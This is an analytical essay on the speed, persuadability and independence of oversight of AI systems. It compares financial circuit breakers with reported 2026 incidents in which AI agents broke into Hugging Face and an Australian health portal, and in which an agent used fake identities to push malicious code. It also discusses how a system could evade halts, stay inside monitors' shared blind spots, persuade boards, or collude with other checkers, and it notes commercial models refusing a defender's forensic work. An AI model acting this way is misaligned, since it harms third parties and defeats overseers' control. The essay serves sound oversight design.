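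Suppose an intruder doubles the number of computers it controls every six hours. The defenders take 10 hours to notice, 6 to find the source, 30 to decide on a shutdown and 2 to carry it out. In those 48 hours the number doubles eight times, so the intruder ends up with 256 computers for each one it started with. If the defenders responded in 24 hours, it would have only 16. Halving the delay therefore cuts the total by a factor of 16, whereas it would only halve the number of computers taken over if the intruder spread at a steady rate.

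Overseers don't always have to go through the stages in order. For example, a bank can freeze an account before it knows who is emptying it. Overseers can also make some decisions beforehand so that they don't have to spend time on them in an emergency.

### Five seconds in 2010

Financial markets have long experience with machines that act faster than their supervisors. In the flash crash, on the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged and largely recovered within minutes. The main official account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by the staffs of the CFTC and SEC, which regulate American futures and securities markets.

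FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that one fund manager's program sold about 35,000 E-Minis, futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, between 2:32 and 2:45 p.m. Over the same period, all investors selling for longer-term reasons sold a net total of about 80,000 contracts, while comparable buyers took only about 50,000. At 2:45:28, an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped trading in the contract for five seconds. Selling pressure then eased, buyers returned and prices began to rise, although the fund's program kept selling until 2:51.

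The timing suggests that the pause helped. A single episode can't prove it, since low prices might have attracted buyers anyway. The pause also didn't prevent a second shortage of buyers, in individual shares, that began at about the same time. In a passage reproduced in Misunderstood Finance's *SEC CFTC issues report on May 6 2010* (2010), the regulators' staffs said pauses could be effective because they give traders time to reassess their strategies and algorithms time to reset.

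The safeguard worked before anyone knew what had caused the crash. Regulators published their explanation on 30 September, almost five months later. They found no market manipulation and attributed the crash to one firm selling quickly to protect itself against losses. In *What caused flash crash*, the journalist Kevin Drum (2010) was not reassured, because regulators can at least watch for manipulation, whereas a large sale is an ordinary event.

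### Forty-five minutes in 2012

Knight Capital, an American trading firm, had no automatic stop of this kind when its software failed on 1 August 2012. In the first 45 minutes of trading, the software sent more than 4 million orders while trying to fill 212 customer orders, according to the regulator's announcement, reproduced in UNSW's *SEC charges Knight Capital with violations of market access rule*. Knight eventually lost more than $460 million, or about $10 million for each of those minutes.

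Knight Capital's staff could have noticed the problem before the firm lost any money. The SEC found that one of Knight's internal systems had sent staff 97 emails pointing to an error before the market opened. Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them. Quimbee's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* adds that the firm kept sending orders while its technicians searched for the fault. Its risk-monitoring tool was not connected to its order-entry system. If it had been, Knight could have stopped trading automatically at a preset limit and looked for the cause afterwards.

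The law already required brokers to limit the risks of their trading, including by checking orders before they reached the market. According to WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*, the SEC adopted this requirement, the Market Access Rule, in 2010, and it took effect in 2011. In October 2013, more than 14 months after its losses, Knight agreed to pay $12 million for breaking the rule. The threat of such a penalty can persuade a firm to install a fast control, but the SEC had no way to stop the orders itself.

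### Deciding in advance

After the flash crash, regulators added more automatic halts. CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) reports that in June 2010 the SEC approved a five-minute halt for any share covered by the new rules whose price moved 10 per cent within five minutes. In 2012, the SEC approved new market-wide halts, which stop trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7 per cent and again if the fall reaches 13 per cent. If the fall reaches 20 per cent, the market closes for the day. The 7 per cent rule stopped trading four times in March 2020.

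Regulators took about two years after the crash to agree on these percentages, but a computer can apply them immediately. The safety board could use the same method. It could not meet during a five-minute emergency, but it could decide months earlier which events would stop an AI system, and require the developer to connect the monitor for those events to the system's off switch.

An institution that relies on automatic halts would still have to foresee what to measure and how long each halt should last. On 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index fell by a little over 9 per cent, short of the 10 per cent needed to trigger the market-wide halts then in force. In FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*, members of an advisory committee said that the five-second pause had worked well but might be too short if major news moved the market.

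A price is also a single number that everyone can see, whereas the board would have to rely on less direct signs of danger, such as unusual network traffic. A very capable system might do harm without producing any of these signs. None of the trading programs in 2010 was trying to defeat the halt. An AI system that was trying could stay just below the threshold or move its work to computers that the halt didn't cover. The exchange had an easier task because it ran the market where the contract traded.

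### Hugging Face, July 2026

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test of their hacking ability. Most of the dates in the following table come from OpenAI's technical report on the incident. The date Hugging Face cut off the agents comes from Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 June | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to suspicious activity, and on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
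| 5 July | After an outage, OpenAI finds that agents have taken control of an internal service, and takes it offline |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes the tests |
| 11–13 July | Agents attack Hugging Face, which cuts off their access on 13 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 19 July | OpenAI receives another alert and begins to stop the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI traces the attack to its own agents and tells Hugging Face |
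| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |
| 25 July | OpenAI stops all training and use of the model mainly responsible |

Attribution took the longest, measured from the start of the attack. Hugging Face cut off the agents within about two days, but nobody connected them with OpenAI until a week after that. Hugging Face wrote in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that it did not know which model the attacker had used. OpenAI found out almost by chance. The programmer Simon Willison recounts in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026) that OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some exposed credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so because of the attack.

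Hugging Face could protect its own systems without knowing who was responsible. But only OpenAI could stop the agents, which kept working inside its research environment. On 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring tool raised an alert at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the tests at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, agents read 956 secrets, including security credentials, and created an administrator account. At 17:34, they also solved a challenge that OpenAI had assigned them.

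If we start from the 27 June alert instead, the worst delay was in deciding what to do. Staff investigated within the day and correctly linked the activity to the test, but they let it continue. On 5 July, OpenAI took the affected service offline and fixed the weaknesses it had found. But the leaders in charge of incident response did not yet understand the importance of the agents' messages to one another, and the tests resumed two days later. OpenAI did not begin its final shutdown until 19 July, 22 days after the 27 June alert.

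Stopping the tests earlier might not have prevented the attack, because the agents later used a different weakness, which they might have found whenever the tests resumed. OpenAI acknowledges that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led it to respond sooner. Outsiders know less about OpenAI's response than about the attack. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July.

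### The Medicare portal

Three weeks before that attack, another OpenAI agent had gained unauthorised access to an Australian government portal for statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI had asked it to research public spending on medicine. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs much of the response to the breach from emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament on 23 November.

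| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 18 June (19 June in Australia) | The agent enters the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI finds the incident in a review of past training and test runs |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public mailbox at Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal |
| 11 September | Agency staff read the email, almost 36 hours after it arrived |
| 15 September | Staff confirm the weakness and take the portal offline |
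| 19 September | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learn of the incident |
| 24 September | The government announces it |
| 6 October | A parliamentary hearing takes place |
| 10 November | The government accepts the 18 recommendations of an official review |

OpenAI took longer to discover the access than to report it. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* dates the discovery to 11 August, 54 days after the access. The company told the government 30 days later, 84 days after the access. It knew from its own records that its agent was responsible, so it didn't have to search for an unknown attacker. In ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'*, OpenAI attributes the month's delay to "validating and investigating the facts".

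The government had not detected the breach, and Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the government's investigation would examine why. Services Australia took more than five and a half days to take the portal offline after OpenAI's email arrived. Nobody read the message for a day and a half, and staff didn't begin to check it until after a weekend. Once staff had confirmed the weakness, executives decided to shut the portal down and did so the same day.

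HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* quotes a home affairs minister as saying that the time between the detection of a software weakness and its exploitation had fallen from about two and a half years to about 10 hours. If that is even roughly right, an agency that waits over a weekend to respond will often be too late.

The delay apparently did little damage this time. The agent saw aggregate statistics and internal file names, and OpenAI found no evidence that it had viewed patient records or kept its access. The agent had also finished long before anybody noticed. If an agent finishes its work within an hour, a response that takes days can only prevent a repeat. If the first act would be irreversible, overseers have to block it beforehand.

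The review may shorten future delays. Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) quotes the review's recommendation that the government consider "mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting". The government also plans a new regulator with power to evaluate AI models and penalise companies. But EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the recommendations do not themselves create a duty to report or set a starting date. Information Age expects AI safety legislation in 2027.

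A reporting deadline would shorten only part of the delay. If the law had required OpenAI to report within three days of discovery, the government would have heard after 57 days instead of 84. A deadline could also discourage companies from searching their old records, because it starts only when they find something. The plan HeadTopics describes, which would give companies some protection from penalties if they report promptly, might reduce this problem. A duty to monitor agents while they work would more directly address the 54 days before discovery.

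### Faster monitors and human decisions

Defenders can also use AI to work faster, as supporters of AI-assisted institutions propose. Hugging Face first detected the July attack with the help of language models that sort through security data. It then used AI agents to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, a job it says would usually take days. It had first tried commercial models, but they refused to process the evidence because their safety filters could not tell a defender from an attacker, so it switched to a model it could run on its own computers. Other defenders may lose time in the same way if they wait for an emergency to choose their tools.

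OpenAI also expanded its automatic monitoring after the incident, and claims the new system would have alerted its security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, but OpenAI reached that conclusion after it knew what to look for. An alert also helps only if the people who receive it act, and the alert of 27 June came two weeks before the attack.

In the example of the intruder that doubles the number of computers it controls every six hours, suppose AI cuts the time needed to notice and act to almost nothing. The total response time falls from 48 hours to 36, and the intruder ends up with 64 times as many computers as it started with, instead of 256 times. But people still spend 30 of those 36 hours deciding. If the intruder doubled its computers every hour, it could take over every computer it could reach within 36 hours. The time people take to decide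 therefore matters more against a faster intruder, even if they decide no more slowly than before.

People can shorten that stage without giving an AI system general authority over the matter. OpenAI's new 30-minute limit on checking severe alerts does this by making a pause the default. The company also aims to send notifications within 30 minutes, and it is developing a way to end tests automatically if nobody responds. Even if each step had taken its full 30 minutes on 19 July, staff would have paused the tests by about 13:03, more than an hour and a half before the agents began reading the secrets, according to OpenAI's chronology. This assumes that the alert would have counted as severe, which is uncertain given the judgment staff made in June.

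A default of this kind changes what happens when people are uncertain or asleep. It also means that overseers can let a simple program stop an AI system within seconds but require people to examine the evidence before restarting it. If the program stops the system by mistake, people lose only time, provided that stopping is safe.

But even rare mistakes add up. If a monitor checks a million runs a day and wrongly stops one in 100,000, it causes ten false stops a day. Staff who keep finding nothing wrong may restart the work without looking closely, or make the monitor less sensitive. A more accurate AI monitor would help, but if it decided which alarms justified a stop, overseers would have to trust its judgment as well as its speed.

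Stopping can also do harm. A stock exchange can close for 15 minutes with modest harm, and OpenAI could halt a test without affecting any customers. An electricity company that relied on an AI system to balance its grid could not switch it off so easily unless it kept staff or simpler software ready to take over. Without that backup, its managers would have good reason to hesitate over every alarm, and they would lose much of the time gained from faster monitoring.

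## Whether overseers can be talked round

After an automatic stop, people must still decide when a system may restart, and the company that owns it, or the system itself, has a strong reason to change their minds. Persuasion is a special threat because the persuader gets approval through the check itself. An intruder who steals a password may set off an alarm, and investigators can trace the theft afterwards. But if somebody talks the safety board into approving a dangerous system, the members vote, record their reasons and sign the certificate as usual. They believe they have done their duty, so they have nothing to report. A single argument might also persuade every member at once, whereas someone bribing a board of five would have to pay each member and rely on all of them to keep quiet.

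Overseers have to be open to persuasion, because a board that nobody could persuade would never approve even a safe system. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. A board that oversees a much more capable system may be unable to inspect the system's reasons properly, and then its members can't tell whether they are being persuaded or manipulated.

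Most experiments measure changes of opinion, such as whether people agree more with a policy after a short conversation. Persuading an official to violate her duty, for example by handing over a password, is probably harder, because she knows it is forbidden and could lose her job. Capturing a whole oversight body requires it to keep serving the wrong party for years, despite staff changes and outside criticism. A system that can shift opinions in ten minutes therefore can't necessarily corrupt an official or capture an agency.

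### How regulators come to serve the regulated

In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that regulation usually benefits the industry it covers, because the industry sought it and helped shape it. An industry can offer politicians votes and money, and may get a subsidy or a rule that keeps competitors out in return. The public pays for this, but each person loses so little that few find it worthwhile to learn what happened.

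Stigler described politicians who knowingly sell regulation to an industry, while later writers described regulators who come to share an industry's view without any bargain. The law professor Wendy Wagner argued in *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture* (2010) that companies can gain control over an agency's decisions by sending it more technical material than their opponents have the resources to work through. James Kwak, another law professor, wrote in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (2014) about regulators who adopt an industry's assumptions because they admire its people or mix with them socially.

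The safety board is vulnerable in both ways. It already depends on the company for most of its evidence. If it also used the company's system to summarise the file and draft its questions, members might see the risks largely as the system described them, even if nobody had lied to or paid them. New members would then inherit the same files, staff and methods.

### A board that reasons perfectly

Good reasoning doesn't fully protect a board from a persuader who chooses what evidence the board sees. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows this with a prosecutor and a judge, and the same numbers work for the safety board. Suppose the board approves any system it considers at least 50 per cent likely to be safe. It thinks a new system is 30 per cent likely to be safe, so without further evidence it refuses. The company chooses the tests but must report the results honestly,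 and the board knows that the company chose them to win approval.

Suppose 30 of 100 such systems are safe. The company picks a set of tests that all 30 safe systems pass, along with 30 of the 70 unsafe ones. The board concludes that a system that passes is 50 per cent likely to be safe, and approves it. It therefore approves 60 systems, 30 of which are unsafe, although nobody has lied to it and it has made no mistake in its reasoning. With perfectly accurate tests, it would have approved only the 30 safe ones.

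The company can do this because the board would have refused every system without the tests, so the company loses nothing when 40 fail. It can design the tests to show that those 40 are certainly unsafe and that the rest are just likely enough to be safe for the board to release them. The board still makes 30 mistakes, as many as it would have made without tests, but it now makes them by releasing unsafe systems instead of refusing safe ones, which is likely to be much worse for everyone else.

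The example helps the board by assuming that the company can't hide a bad result. But it also assumes, in the company's favor, that the company knows the board's threshold and can find tests with exactly the right error rates. A very capable AI system would probably be better than any company is now at working out the threshold and finding such tests.

Suppose a rival developer runs a conclusive test on each system that passes, and publishes the result. The tests expose the 30 unsafe systems, so the board approves only the 30 safe ones. The theory of rival experts predicts this benefit, but Gentzkow and Kamenica (2017), in *Competition in Persuasion*, found that competition doesn't always bring out more information. The outcome depends on which tests each side can run, and a rival without access to the system might have nothing to add.

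### Five members and one argument

A persuader who can't control the tests still has to win enough votes. Suppose five members vote on a release, and the persuader has the same chance of swaying each of them. The table gives the chance that the persuader gets a dangerous system approved.

| Chance of swaying each member | Majority rule, members independent | Unanimity rule, members independent | Either rule, one argument moves all or none |
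|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 16% | 0.2% | 30% |
| 60% | 68% | 8% | 60% |
| 90% | 99% | 59% | 90% |

If a persuader has a 30 per cent chance of convincing each member, five independent members are safer than one, and a unanimity rule makes approval very unlikely. Neither the extra members nor the unanimity rule helps if the same argument works on everybody. If the members are either all convinced or all unconvinced in just a tenth of cases, and respond independently in the rest, the risk of approval under the unanimity rule rises from 0.2 to 3.2 per cent.

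Real members would seldom be independent, because they read the same file, attend the same hearings and talk to one another, and some may use the same AI adviser. A majority vote also gives less protection than a single decision-maker when the persuader is more likely than not to sway each member.

*Persuading Voters* (Alonso and Câmara, 2016) combines voting with a persuader, in this case a politician, who designs the test. In the model, the politician can exploit any rule short of unanimity by choosing a test whose different results win over different coalitions. On the safety board, one result might reassure the members who worry about hacking and another those who worry about medical errors, with either group large enough to complete a majority. Under simple majority rule, the politician's influence may leave most voters worse off. The paper also identifies conditions under which most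 voters would prefer a supermajority or unanimity rule, because the politician would then have to supply a more informative test.

### What the experiments have measured

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) studied what makes AI persuasive. The researchers had 76,977 adults in the UK discuss political issues with 19 language models, for nine minutes on average. They measured the effect as how much more these people agreed with a political statement than a control group did, on a 100-point scale. A conversation was 41 to 52 per cent more persuasive than a 200-word message written by the same model, and between 36 and 42 per cent of one model's effect remained a month later.

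Model size mattered less than many people feared. Using ten times as much computing power in training made a model about 1.6 points more persuasive, and tailoring the conversation to the individual added less than one point. Two versions of GPT-4o of the same size but with different later training differed by 3.5 points. A small open model given extra training for persuasion matched a much larger commercial one, so restricting access to the largest models would not stop people from obtaining this ability.

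The models were most persuasive when they supplied a lot of information, and those that supplied the most also tended to be less accurate. In the researchers' checks, 81 per cent of all claims were rated accurate. But when the newer version of GPT-4o was told to argue from facts and evidence, only 62 per cent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model and method would shift opinion by about 16 points, with nearly 30 per cent of its claims inaccurate. The false claims were probably a by-product, since telling a model to invent facts did not make it more persuasive.

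A year later, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared newer models with skilled human persuaders. Across four experiments, 6,923 people had 18,978 text conversations without being told whether the other party was human. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours preparing and competed for a top prize of £1,000.

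The AI systems shifted opinion by 8.2 points more than ordinary people, 5.9 more than professional canvassers and 4.6 more than the elite debaters. Many of the debaters returned for about eight hours of coaching, where they could practise against the AI and see what it would have said in their place. They still trailed it by 4.1 points. None of the 318 estimates for individual persuaders was above the AI average.

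The AI systems' lead seems to have come mainly from how much information they gave. Their replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held the AI systems to roughly human length and speed, the number of checkable claims in each conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and the lead over the coached debaters disappeared. People's impressions were little help in checking accuracy, since whether they felt their partner had made things up had almost no relation to the share of the partner's claims that were false.

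When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, the AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was too small to detect.

A 13-point shift would move a board member who started at 40 out of 100 past the midpoint, but one who started at 10 would reach only 23. This comparison is rough, because agreeing with a policy is different from being confident that a system is safe. Participants had no responsibility for the outcome and no colleagues to consult. Knowledge of the issue helped a little. The AI systems' lead over human persuaders was 5.4 points among people who knew more about it and 7.0 among those who knew less.

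It is unclear how much of this carries over to ordinary life. Vanguard's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025) reports that, in experiments, about one in ten opposition supporters in Canada and Poland changed their voting intention after talking to a chatbot, compared with about one in 25 in the United States. David Rand, a senior author of the research, cautioned that voting intentions are not the same as actual votes. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that there is no evidence of such power outside studies, even though every political campaign and intelligence agency has access to it. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, agrees that AI's advantage over professionals probably doesn't extend to the real world yet, but warns that researchers understand AI's ability to persuade much less well than its ability to do mathematics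 or hack.

One plausible explanation is that few voters will spend 14 minutes reading a chatbot's arguments unless somebody pays them. This is less reassuring for the safety board, because its members are paid to read long submissions and can't ignore the company. In this respect, they are more like the participants in the experiments than like voters. Unlike the participants, though, they have weeks to think and can hear from the company's opponents.

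### An agent and a software maintainer

In July 2026, an AI agent tried to persuade a real person whose job included acting as a check. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had set several models a hacking challenge on a simulated network. It had given them internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) lists 19 unauthorised actions that agents took on the live internet, across 10 of the 122 runs. Anthropic's model Mythos 5 took 17 of them.

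In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public open-source project. A maintainer had to approve the code first, so the agent pressed for approval under fake identities it had created. The maintainer refused. Nobody had instructed the agent to deceive anyone. According to a passage from the model's technical report quoted by Willison, it is uncertain how far the model recognised that it was acting against real people. In some runs, faulty instructions had also led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the challenge without exceeding its limits.

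This was a success for human oversight, and the persuader was one of the strongest models of the time. But it was only one refusal, and AISI says the margin was narrow in several cases and depended on human vigilance. Mitchell (2026) reports in *AI agent used fake identities to push malicious code* that security specialists responded by warning about approval processes that rely on one person's judgement.

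An agent can also approach many people until one agrees. If each of 100 maintainers independently had a 1 per cent chance of giving in, the agent would have a 63 per cent chance of persuading at least one. If only one safety board could approve a release, the agent couldn't turn to another board after a refusal. It might still try each member of the board's staff, which is a reason not to let any of them approve anything alone.

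### Persuading people against their own interests

Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not be meaningfully better than trained people at persuading anyone to act against their own self-interest. The closest test so far is another of the 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, in which people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Some first talked to an AI system, and others to canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with a control group, the AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence, and the canvassers raised it by about 7 pence.

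This is a large difference, but it doesn't refute the prediction. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor had already objected to an earlier test in which people could donate a £20 bonus to charity, because people often do that voluntarily. Giving up a pound is an even smaller sacrifice. A proper test would have to ask people to do something that seriously harmed them, which no ethics committee is likely to allow.

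The reasoning behind the prediction now looks weaker, though. If trained people were already close to the limit of what persuasion can achieve, AI should not have beaten the debaters so clearly. Narayanan and Kapoor might reply that the AI's lead came largely from writing faster, and that their prediction allowed for minor human limitations. That may save the prediction, but a board talked round by an AI would be no better off if the AI's only advantage was speed.

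Self-interest may also give oversight bodies less protection than the prediction suggests. A member who approves a dangerous system thinks it is safe, so she doesn't see herself as acting against her own interests. Approving it may be the easier choice, since it ends the argument and pleases the company. The persuader therefore only needs to change her opinion, and most of the experiments measured changes of opinion. Self-interest and duty protect better against requests that an official can recognise as improper.

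Discussions of this danger often mention games that Eliezer Yudkowsky began playing in 2002. He played an AI system confined to a computer, and a volunteer tried to resist releasing it during a text conversation of at least two hours. By his own account, he won three games out of five. This suggests that some people who feel sure they would refuse are mistaken, but it proves little else, because both players were human, the volunteers chose to take part, and giving in would have caused no danger. Yudkowsky also never published the conversations, so nobody else can judge why he won.

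### Defences for oversight bodies

Some defences help members judge arguments better, while others limit what the persuader can say or what the members can decide. The first kind is likely to weaken sooner as persuaders improve.

Opposing counsel is an old defence that relies on judgement. In the experiments, people heard only one side, and a well-prepared opponent might have undone much of the effect. But a human advocate arguing against a superintelligence would be in a worse position than the champion debaters. As in AI debate, the board would need an AI opponent of comparable ability that was really trying to win.

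AI aides could check claims as they arrived. This would be valuable because the people in the experiments could hardly tell true claims from false ones, and nobody can check 37 claims during a 14-minute conversation. But if the persuader also misled the aide, members might be worse off than without one, because they would think the claims had been checked.

Requiring more confidence before approval makes a board much harder to exploit. In Kamenica and Gentzkow's example, if a share *p* of systems is safe and the board requires a higher confidence *t*, a persuader who chooses the tests can get at most *p*/*t* of all systems approved. The table shows the result when 30 systems in 100 are safe.

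| Confidence the board requires | Systems approved out of 100 | Unsafe systems among them |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60 | 30 |
| 75% | 40 | 10 |
| 90% | 33.3 | 3.3 |
| 99% | 30.3 | 0.3 |

Raising the threshold from 50 to 90 per cent prevents almost nine tenths of the wrongful approvals. The board may then have to refuse many safe systems if no available test can justify that much confidence. Because members judge their own confidence, a far better persuader could also get past this threshold by convincing them that weak evidence was strong.

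Rules about events are less exposed to persuasion. The board could decide in advance that nobody may release a system until two outside laboratories have run a given set of tests and published specified results. A clerk can check whether this has happened without weighing any argument. The persuader would have to influence the laboratories, design a system that passed the tests while remaining dangerous, or talk somebody into making an exception. The rule should therefore allow no exceptions, and changes to it should take effect only after a long delay.

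Delay can also give persuasion time to wear off. In the 2025 experiments, more than half of one model's effect faded within a month, so a board might hear the evidence, end all contact with the company and vote several weeks later. Rotation is a stronger defence, because a new panel that had never met the company could take the final vote. It would also make cultural capture less likely. However, new members know less about the subject and may depend more on the company for information. Neither defence would do much against a persuader that could reach members again before the vote, and nobody has yet tested whether repeated conversations make the effects last.

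Restricted channels have the best experimental support. Limits on length and speed removed the AI systems' lead over the coached debaters, but those debaters still moved opinion by nearly 10 points, so the limits did not make the systems harmless. The board could restrict the channel much further. If a system could only choose one of four answers to each of ten fixed questions, it would have about a million possible replies but could not compose an argument, so greater skill at arguing would not help it. It could still lie, and the board would lose any explanation it might have given.

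This defence holds against a very strong persuader only if the persuader has no other way to reach the members. The fake identities in the AISI case show why a ban on private contact would not be enough, since members might not know whom they were talking to. The board would have to verify the identity of everyone who made a submission and put every submission on the record. It would be much harder to protect members from what they read in newspapers or heard from friends.

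Requiring a supermajority helps as long as the persuader is fairly weak and members make different mistakes, so a board that does this should have its members hear different experts. Against a persuader with a 90 per cent chance of swaying each member, even requiring all five members of a board to agree would fail more often than not.

It is also safer to require unanimity for a release or a restart but let any single member order a stop. If stopping a running system required a unanimous vote, a persuader who wanted to keep it running would need to sway only one of the five members. With a 30 per cent chance of swaying each, the persuader would succeed 83 per cent of the time. If any member can order a stop, a competitor might talk one into stopping a harmless system, but the board can undo that mistake later.

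Very narrow channels and fixed rules about events are the most durable of these defences against a persuader far more capable than those tested, because they leave little that anybody can be argued out of. But somebody must still be able to change them. If that is the legislature, the persuader can try to win over its members and their voters instead, with much less restriction on what it may say to them. A rule that nobody could change would prevent this, but it would also keep a system locked up after people had found good evidence that it was safe.

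## Whether AI checkers would stay independent

A board facing a persuasive AI system might use AI aides to check the system's claims and an AI opponent to argue against it. Adding more checkers helps only if they fail on different occasions. They could collude, cooperating when they are supposed to check each other, and not report violations they detect. Even honest checkers could all miss the same violation if they share blind spots because they learned from the same data, went through similar training or run on the same weights.

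An honest checker that misses violations needs a different remedy from a colluding one. Developers can train an honest checker on the kind of violation it missed, but the same training might only teach a colluding checker what its overseers now look for.

### What a second checker adds

Suppose each of two AI checkers misses 10 per cent of violations. If their misses are independent, the second also misses a tenth of what the first missed, so 1 per cent of violations get past both. If the second instead misses 60 per cent of what the first missed, 6 per cent get past both. Testing each checker alone would not reveal the difference, because each would still miss 10 per cent.

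A third checker of the same kind adds very little. A simple explanation for the 6 per cent would be that all checkers of this kind share a blind spot covering about 5.8 per cent of violations, and that each independently misses about 4.4 per cent of the rest. Two checkers then catch nearly everything outside the blind spot, and a third also misses everything inside it.

| Checkers | Violations that all of them miss |
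|---|---|
| One | 10% |
| Two of the same kind | 6% |
| Three of the same kind | 5.8% |
| Ten of the same kind | 5.8% |
| Two of the same kind, plus an unrelated one that misses 30% | 1.8% |

The unrelated checker in the last row is three times as likely as the others to miss a violation, but adding it catches more violations than adding eight more copies of the others.

These figures assume that violations fall at random. A system that knew about the blind spot could confine its violations to it, and all ten checkers would miss every one. Rost worried that accountability mechanisms would fail together in this way, and researchers can begin to measure how often this happens with AI checkers.

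### How alike AI models' mistakes are

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, pairs gave the same wrong answer in 60 per cent of such cases on average, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked wrong answers at random. Among 349 models on another, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent. (The 60 per cent in the example is instead how often the second checker errs at all when the first does.) More accurate models agreed more on their mistakes, even when they came from different companies.

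Kim and colleagues also had some models mark other models' answers. A model overrated less accurate models because it accepted mistakes it would have made too, and it underrated more accurate ones because it marked their right answers wrong whenever its own answer was wrong. A weak checker overseeing a much stronger system could therefore mark good work as wrong while approving errors it shares with that system.

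Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, introduced a measure of similarity called CAPA, which allows for the fact that two accurate models will often agree simply because both are right:

(observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance).

The two checkers in the example agree on 92 per cent of violations, since both catch 86 per cent and both miss 6 per cent. Independent checkers of the same accuracy would agree on 82 per cent. The score is (0.92 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or about 0.56, where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means complete agreement. The full version also uses the probability each model assigns to each answer, and counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement.

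Goel and colleagues asked nine models to judge the answers of 39 others without an answer key. The judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, with an average correlation of 0.84 between similarity and score. One judge from the Qwen family rated a small Qwen model 71 per cent correct and a larger Llama model 67 per cent, but on a multiple-choice version of the test the Qwen model scored 41 per cent and the Llama model 51. The preference was weaker but remained after the researchers controlled for accuracy. In a separate comparison of 130 models, more capable models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. If that trend continues, AI checkers will become less independent as people come to depend on them more.

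A 2026 study put a number on how much independence a panel loses. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide how pairs of short texts related to each other, for example whether one followed from the other. If *k* judges have an average error correlation of *r*, they carry about as much information as

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

independent judges. On the main dataset *r* was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth about 2.2. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise this above 2.6. All nine were wrong on 5.1 per cent of the questions, where independent judges would have left fewer than one such question in a thousand. Even when all nine gave the same answer, it was wrong about one time in eleven.

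At that correlation, if two checkers each missed 10 per cent of violations, about 4.5 per cent would get past both, so the 6 per cent in the example is somewhat pessimistic but plausible. The panel could still help. A single judge was wrong about 32 per cent of the time, so a rule that let any one of the nine raise an alarm might miss far less than one judge would. It would also raise many false alarms, because all nine were right on only 29 per cent of the questions.

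Kohli counted a judge as wrong when it disagreed with the majority of 100 people. Some of the questions were ambiguous, so a few of the shared "errors" may have been reasonable readings. These studies also used questions with a fixed set of answers. Recognising a violation that somebody has hidden is a different skill, and models' errors might overlap more or less there.

### Whether AI systems could trust each other

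Yudkowsky and Soares expect AI systems to be able to inspect one another's minds. In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they add that such systems might redesign themselves so that others could see they were trustworthy. They admit this may sound like a lot of trouble, but think the deals it would make possible could be worth the effort. They also treat any number of AI instances working towards the same end as pieces of one AI. On that view, a board that set ten copies of a system to watch one another might have only one checker, or none.

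AI systems can collude without sharing the same goals. Suppose two systems each have the goal of controlling a data centre alone. If they cover for each other and escape, each has an even chance of getting it. If either reports the other and people then shut both down, neither gets anything. Both therefore do better by colluding and competing for the data centre afterwards. This incentive disappears if their goals are exact opposites, so that whatever one gains the other loses, but developers can't yet set a model's goals that precisely.

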